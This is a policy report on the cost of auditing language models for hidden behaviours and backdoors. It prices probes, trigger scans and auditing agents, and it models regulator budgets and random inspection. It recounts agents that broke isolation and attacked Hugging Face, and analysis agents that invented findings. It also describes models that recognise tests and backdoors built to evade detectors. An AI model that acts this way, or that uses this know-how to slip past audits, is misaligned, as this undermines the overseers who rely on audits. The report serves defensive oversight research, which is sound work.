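Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a probe could identify test prompts from a model's activations, and reports that this followed a power law in model size across 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. But the analysis included only a few sizes from most model families and left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern.

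In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and found no such law. In six Qwen 2.5 models, the probe's ROC-AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovered. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. The probe signal also poorly predicted whether a model could say that it was looking at a test. This evidence is enough to reject a universal exponent, but it covers models only up to 32 billion parameters, and larger models with more elaborate training may behave differently.

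Auditors can also use compute to make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes audits in which a model repeatedly criticises and improves the scenario. Compared with ordinary audits that used the same amount of compute, the suspect models mentioned less often that they were being tested, but they also showed less worrying behaviour. They may behave better in realistic situations, or the improved scenarios may put less pressure on them. Realism is also hard to measure. The three AI judges that Slater and colleagues used barely agreed on which audits were realistic, partly because nearly all their ratings fell in a narrow range.

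Sometimes no amount of compute is enough for an audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Running the same tests more times would not have solved this problem.

### Which rule suits which method

The table gives the rule that seems to suit each method best and the resulting increase in compute when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

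| Method | Rule | Increase in compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling prompts for a rare behaviour | Constant number of tests, raised in line with use | 10 times, before any growth in use | Arithmetic, if the rate stays the same |
| Probes for a known behaviour | Fewer labels as models grow | About 3 times | Measured from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but not on dormant backdoors |
| BAIT | Constant number of tests | 10 times, or more with a larger vocabulary | Detection tested up to 70 billion parameters |
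| Activation matching | Constant number of prompts | 10 times | A guess, since the tests covered only 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Searching leaked training texts | Constant share | Up to 100 times | Derived above, with a scanner tested up to 14 billion parameters |
| Replaying part of the training | Constant share | 100 times | Arithmetic, if the attacker tampers with the same fraction of the run |
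| Auditing agents | Stop when findings stop | Unknown | Measured for abilities, not for hidden behaviours |

If the number of audit tokens grows as N^k, where N is the number of parameters, audit compute grows as N^(1+k) and its share of training compute grows as N^(k−1). In the table, k ranges from about −1/2 for probes to 1 for leaked texts and replay. If two methods with these values need the same number of tokens at 10 billion parameters, they differ by a factor of 1,000 at 1 trillion. An average k would be wrong for nearly every method.

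To measure k for one method, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour in models of several sizes and record how much compute the method needs to find it at fixed rates of misses and false alarms. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Training four models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from scratch would cost about $280,000, but fine-tuning public models would be much cheaper.

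Even then, the forecast for the largest models would be rough. If the measured compute were half the true value for the smallest model tested and twice the true value for the largest, the estimate of k would be too high by 0.4. Extending the line to 1 trillion parameters would then overstate the compute budget by a factor of eight.

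## Setting a regulator's evaluation budget

Nobody has measured how the cost of finding hidden behaviours grows with model size, but a regulator still has to request a specific sum each year. The budgets of existing public evaluators give a rough idea of the amount.

### What public evaluators have

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best funded. It reports having £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the £120 million is $161 million and the annual £66 million is about $89 million. The new money may cover several years, so adding the two figures could be misleading.

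The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its budget as $11.0 million for fiscal year 2026, with a request for $28.0 million in 2027. Members of the House of Representatives cite a budget of $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and IFP, a think tank that considers CAISI badly under-resourced, cites $15 million.

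The clearest figures for the EU's AI Office are headcounts. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units most involved in enforcement at 71 people, with about 40 more posts due in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

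The table compares these resources with the $250 million of computing needed to train a 1-trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. The EU row assumes that each of the 71 people costs $20,000 a month, the rate used earlier, which is probably more than the Commission pays.

| Public body | Annual budget | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | 35% |
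| EU enforcement units | $17 million | 7% |
| US CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | 4% |
| US CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | 11% |

None of these bodies can spend its whole budget on looking for hidden behaviours. NIST, for example, also wants CAISI to test models for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models.

### What the law provides

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed the AI Office to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, where necessary, access to the models themselves. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks must also address large-scale dangers, including loss of control, and searching for hidden objectives would be part of that.

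An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

At the federal level, the US has only promises from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

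None of the three schemes appears to require auditors to look for hidden behaviours or to use a minimum amount of compute. A developer could meet the requirements with an audit that covered only its paperwork and its tests for dangerous abilities.

### An audit with plenty of compute

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident. The investigators already knew about the misbehaviour, so their job was easier than looking for a dormant backdoor, but the investigation shows what can delay an audit when computing is free.

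Three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. At $1,000 per person per day, their 18 person-days on site would have cost $18,000, so the credits were worth about 22 times as much as the labour.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions, so they couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a slightly longer period, starting on 26 June, though nearly all the material it read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that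 its agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and were still breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the investigators could not prompt it. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. The lack of access ruled out almost every method priced so far, because those methods involve running the suspect model or reading its weights.

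The audit was originally planned for two days on site, during which OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI later invited the team back twice and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the audit had ended on schedule, the team would have seen less than a quarter of them.

Even with the data and the computing, three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the three people. More credits would have produced more analysis for the same three people to check.

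OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, so all of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

### How far one resource can replace another

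Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure these trade-offs. They trained small networks called probes to act as the auditor in three tasks with known answers. They varied the probe's access to the model, the amount of data and the size of the probe, and repeated each combination 64 times. Then they drew lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

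In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, it had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained more than 3,000 tiny classifiers for the first two tasks.

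| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers | ROC-AUC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | First layer of activations adds 0.13 to ROC-AUC, later ones at most 0.01 each | Adds 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

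Access to the model's internals was easiest to replace in the fairness task. A fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough queries and a large enough probe gained little from that access. When answers were swapped, nothing could replace it, because the final yes-or-no answer contains no sign of which input produced it.

Lie detection came somewhere between the two, and how well transcripts could replace activations depended on the model. With Mistral's model, enough transcripts made up for the lack of activations, but on average across the four models they fell slightly short. Probes that read only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A legal minimum of access that worked for Gemma could therefore be too low for Mistral's model.

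Scores were about 0.3 lower on kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, and making the probe 25 times larger raised those scores by only 0.03 on average.

Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the number of parameters in the probe. The largest probe in the lie-detection task had about 30,000 parameters per layer of access, so running it takes almost no computation. Their finding that compute helps little therefore doesn't apply to a regulator's budget for sampling millions of prompts or searching for triggers. None of the three tasks is a search for a backdoor. The maps of trade-offs also show the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the test data, whereas an auditor would have to pick a probe without knowing which one would do best.

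The method could be useful to a regulator. It requires full access to a model and advance knowledge of what is hidden in it, and a public laboratory could have both by planting backdoors in open models. The laboratory could then measure how much access each search method needs before anyone writes a figure into law.

### A budget for one model

The table shows the cost of a full audit of the running example, using the earlier rates of $1,000 a day for staff and $2.74 per H100-hour for computing.

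| Line | FLOP | Computing | Staff | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 3 million ordinary prompts, with a second model grading the answers | 1.2e21 | $2,500 | $31,000 | Behaviours a grader recognises, if they appear at least once in a million prompts |
| Trigger scans with BAIT and Microsoft's scanner | 3.5e19 | $73 | $2,000 | Fixed outputs, and short trigger phrases that the model has memorised |
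| Comparing activations with a reference model on a million prompts | 2.4e19 | $51 | $2,800 | Backdoors set off by a topic that the prompts happen to cover |
| Auditing agents, with 47 investigations and 2,100 role-play tests | 3.0e19 | $63 | $10,000 | Objectives that show in conversation, even if one investigation in 16 finds them |
| 30 questions about each of 10,000 people, companies and countries | 3.0e19 | $63 | $3,100 | Loyalty to a name on the list, if direct questions reveal it about 10% of the time |
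| Everything else | None | None | $120,000 | Nothing directly |
| Total | 1.3e21 | $2,750 | $168,900 | |

Nearly all the staff cost in the first five lines is for checking false alarms and wrong guesses, except for the scans, where the estimate allows two days to interpret the results. For the comparison, about 135 groups of prompts would stand out by chance, and the estimate allows ten minutes to check each. The last line covers four people's work for six weeks to negotiate access, adapt the tools, follow up real findings and write the report. It is the largest figure in the table and the least certain.

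The audit costs about $172,000, or 7% of what it costs to train the model. It uses only 0.11% as much compute as training. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the computing bill would rise to $11,000, but staff would still account for most of the audit's cost.

Computing costs more when the model works as an agent on long jobs. Running a thousand jobs of 50 million tokens each, with a second model reading every job, would take 2e22 FLOP and cost $42,000. That is 15 times as much as all the other computing, and the test would detect only misbehaviour that appeared in at least 0.3% of jobs.

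Some hidden behaviours would probably escape every method in the budget. Suppose someone trained the model to slant its advice after a secret six-word phrase, but not after similar phrases. Sampling and BAIT would almost certainly miss this behaviour, and Microsoft's scanner would catch it only if the model leaked its training examples. An auditing agent would see only ordinary advice.

### Ten models a year

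A regulator that audits ten such models a year also needs people to develop tools, and it needs to know how often its audits miss something. It can measure this by planting behaviours in copies of the models and mixing those copies in with the real ones, without telling the audit team which is which.

| Annual line | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing for ten standard audits | $27,500 |
| Checking false alarms and other results | $489,000 |
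| Audit teams | $1.2 million |
| 1,000 long agent jobs per model | $420,000 |
| Five people developing and testing tools | $1.2 million |
| Twenty copies with planted behaviours | $363,000 |
| Total | $3.7 million |

The planted copies go through every part of the audit except sampling and the long jobs. If the team caught 15 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on behaviours of that kind would be 51% to 91%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than a report that the auditors found no problems. The rate would probably be lower against a real attacker, who would know more than the regulator's staff about hiding that particular behaviour.

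All the computing in this budget would take 19 H100s running for a year. AISI's access to public computing should easily cover that, and CAISI could rent that much for about $450,000.

For ten models with 1 trillion parameters, the same tests would take ten times as much computing, and the total cost would rise to about $7.8 million. That is 9% of AISI's annual funding and 71% of CAISI's current budget. CAISI would struggle to pay for the tests alongside its other work now, but it could probably afford them with the $28 million requested for 2027.

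### Who pays

The training runs for those ten larger models would cost $2.5 billion, so a 0.3% levy on training compute would pay for all the audits. Developers could easily afford this, but keeping the auditor independent of whoever pays is harder.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead collect the levy and assign the auditors.

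Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem completely. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it says its decisions during drafting and redaction were influenced by the awareness that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that needs an invitation has to think about the next one, whoever pays its salaries. A legal right of access like the EU's would help more here than a larger budget.

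Free credits can create the same kind of dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits, according to HM Treasury. A regulator that audits the two companies' models for hidden behaviours, which the lab won't do, should pay for its own computing. Based on the budget above, it can probably afford to.

### Auditing every model or a random few

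A regulator can save money by auditing a random selection of models if the threat of an audit makes developers behave. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a developer could gain g by hiding a problem it knows about. The regulator audits the model with probability a, and an audit finds the problem with probability d. If that happens, the developer loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average, hiding the problem is worth

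(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × F

and this is zero when

a = g / [d × (g + F)]

Take a gain of $30 million and a fine of $300 million, which is 3% of turnover for a company with sales of $10 billion. The share of models that the regulator must audit then depends on how good the audits are:

| Chance that an audit finds the problem | Share of models to audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 45% |
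| 5% | 182%, which is impossible |

At this level of fine, the regulator can deter the developer by auditing two models in ten if the detection rate is 50%. If the rate is below about 9%, even auditing every model wouldn't be enough.

The regulator also has to keep its word. If developers know they will face audits, they stop hiding problems, and then each audit looks like a waste of $172,000. A regulator that decides case by case will be tempted to skip some. Suppose an undetected problem would do $100 million of harm. At a 50% detection rate, an audit is worth its price only if the chance that the developer is hiding something exceeds

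172,000 / (0.5 × 100 million) = 0.34%

In equilibrium, therefore, the regulator audits 18% of models and developers hide problems in about 0.34% of all models. Raising the fine tenfold would cut the audit rate to 2% but leave the hiding rate the same, because the hiding rate depends only on the regulator's costs and losses. A law that committed the regulator to auditing slightly more than 18% of models would do better, because developers would then expect to lose money by hiding a problem.

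This reasoning works for a developer that knows about the problem and has money to lose. It doesn't work for an outsider who poisoned the training data, because the developer would pay the fine, or for an insider who thinks nobody will trace the backdoor. An audit helps against these attackers only if it finds the backdoor in the model being audited. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and audits find half of them, auditing every model is worthwhile only if an undetected backdoor does at least $344 million of harm on average. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, the threshold is $34 million.

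A mixed policy would cover both threats at moderate cost. The four cheaper lines of the audit, from the scans to the questions about named people and companies, cost about $18,000 per model, including the checking. Adding ten days of staff time would bring the cost of this light audit to $28,000. Giving eight models the light audit and two the full one would cost about $570,000, compared with $1.7 million for ten full audits. The regulator should choose the two models at random, and only after each developer has committed to its final weights. Otherwise a developer could remove hidden behaviours from the models it knew would get the full audit.

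### What to keep secret and what to share

The earlier experiments showed that attackers who know a detection method can often train a model to evade it, so a regulator has a reason to keep its tools private.

But secrecy has drawbacks too. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen, and a company facing a fine of 3% of turnover will want to challenge the evidence. A court would struggle to accept a score from a test that nobody is allowed to examine. A method also seems unlikely to stay secret for long if several governments and contractors use it.

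A reasonable compromise is to publish the general methods and their measured error rates but keep the details private, including the exact prompts, the list of names in the loyalty questions, the thresholds and the planted behaviours in the control copies. The regulator could replace these details every year at little cost. Secrecy would work well for prompts and lists, since an attacker can't easily train against questions they have never seen. It would be less effective for a method such as activation matching, where the attacker only needs to know what the auditor measures.

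Governments can save money by sharing tools. If the UK, the US and the EU each employed five people to build the same tools, they would spend a total of $3.6 million a year, compared with $1.2 million for one shared team. If each audited ten models a year, sharing the team would cut the development cost per audit from $120,000 to $40,000. However, all three would then miss whatever the shared tools miss. In the experiment with two auditor models described earlier, the choice of auditor could decide whether a model passed, which suggests that some duplication is worth paying for. The governments would keep most of the saving if they shared scanners but used separate prompts and auditing agents.

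### Buying compute or demanding access

For an auditor who can only send prompts, more computing soon becomes a poor substitute for more access to the model. In the running example, trying every two-token trigger costs $4.2 million, while BAIT costs $42 but needs the model's output probabilities.

Increasing the sampling in the standard audit from 3 million prompts to 30 million would cost another $23,000 in computing and $280,000 in checking. The audit could then expect to see behaviours as rare as one in 10 million prompts, rather than one in a million. For much less money, a regulator could require the developer to hand over the copy of the model it saved after pretraining, which would give the auditor a baseline for every later change to the model. Training records would also let the auditor replay parts of the training run, though they wouldn't reveal poison in the declared data.

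Giving auditors access to a model creates risks for the developer. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data, and handing over the weights is riskier still. A developer can reduce the risk by having the auditors work on its premises, as OpenAI did with METR, but the developer then controls the machines and the data. A regulator might do better to run its own software on the developer's hardware, with its own staff watching. The regulator would need extra technical staff for this, and it still couldn't prove that the weights on the machine were the ones the developer planned to release.

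An agency with a fixed budget should probably spend little on compute until it has obtained the model's weights, an earlier copy of the model and enough time. The main exception is evaluating long agent tasks, where the auditor has to pay for many tokens whatever its level of access.

### The case against a larger budget

Some opponents of large audit budgets argue that more money won't help detect what no method can find. The evidence in the earlier sections mostly supports them, because some backdoors would escape an audit of any size. AISI, which has more money than any other public evaluator, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

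An expensive audit could also make people too confident. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden behaviour. If an audit catches half of those models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one to about 0.5%. If the audit catches only 5% of them, the chance falls to about 0.95%, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent. The public would see the same announcement in both cases, and a large budget would make the weaker audit sound more convincing than it should.

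A regulator with money may still struggle to hire staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office that had more than 125 people but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office has since found a chief scientific adviser, but few people can do this work, and AI companies also want to hire them. Governments could also spend the money on security against insiders, or on testing for biological and cyber threats, where the methods are better.

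These objections are strongest against buying more compute for existing methods. They are weaker against the standard audit, which costs little compared with training and would catch careless attackers and crude backdoors. They hardly apply to the budget lines for developing tools and planting test behaviours. If good methods are lacking, more research is the obvious thing to pay for, and the copies with planted behaviours would show whether it was working. Those two lines account for about $1.6 million of the $3.7 million budget. A regulator with twice as much money would do better to expand them than to run the same scans ten times.
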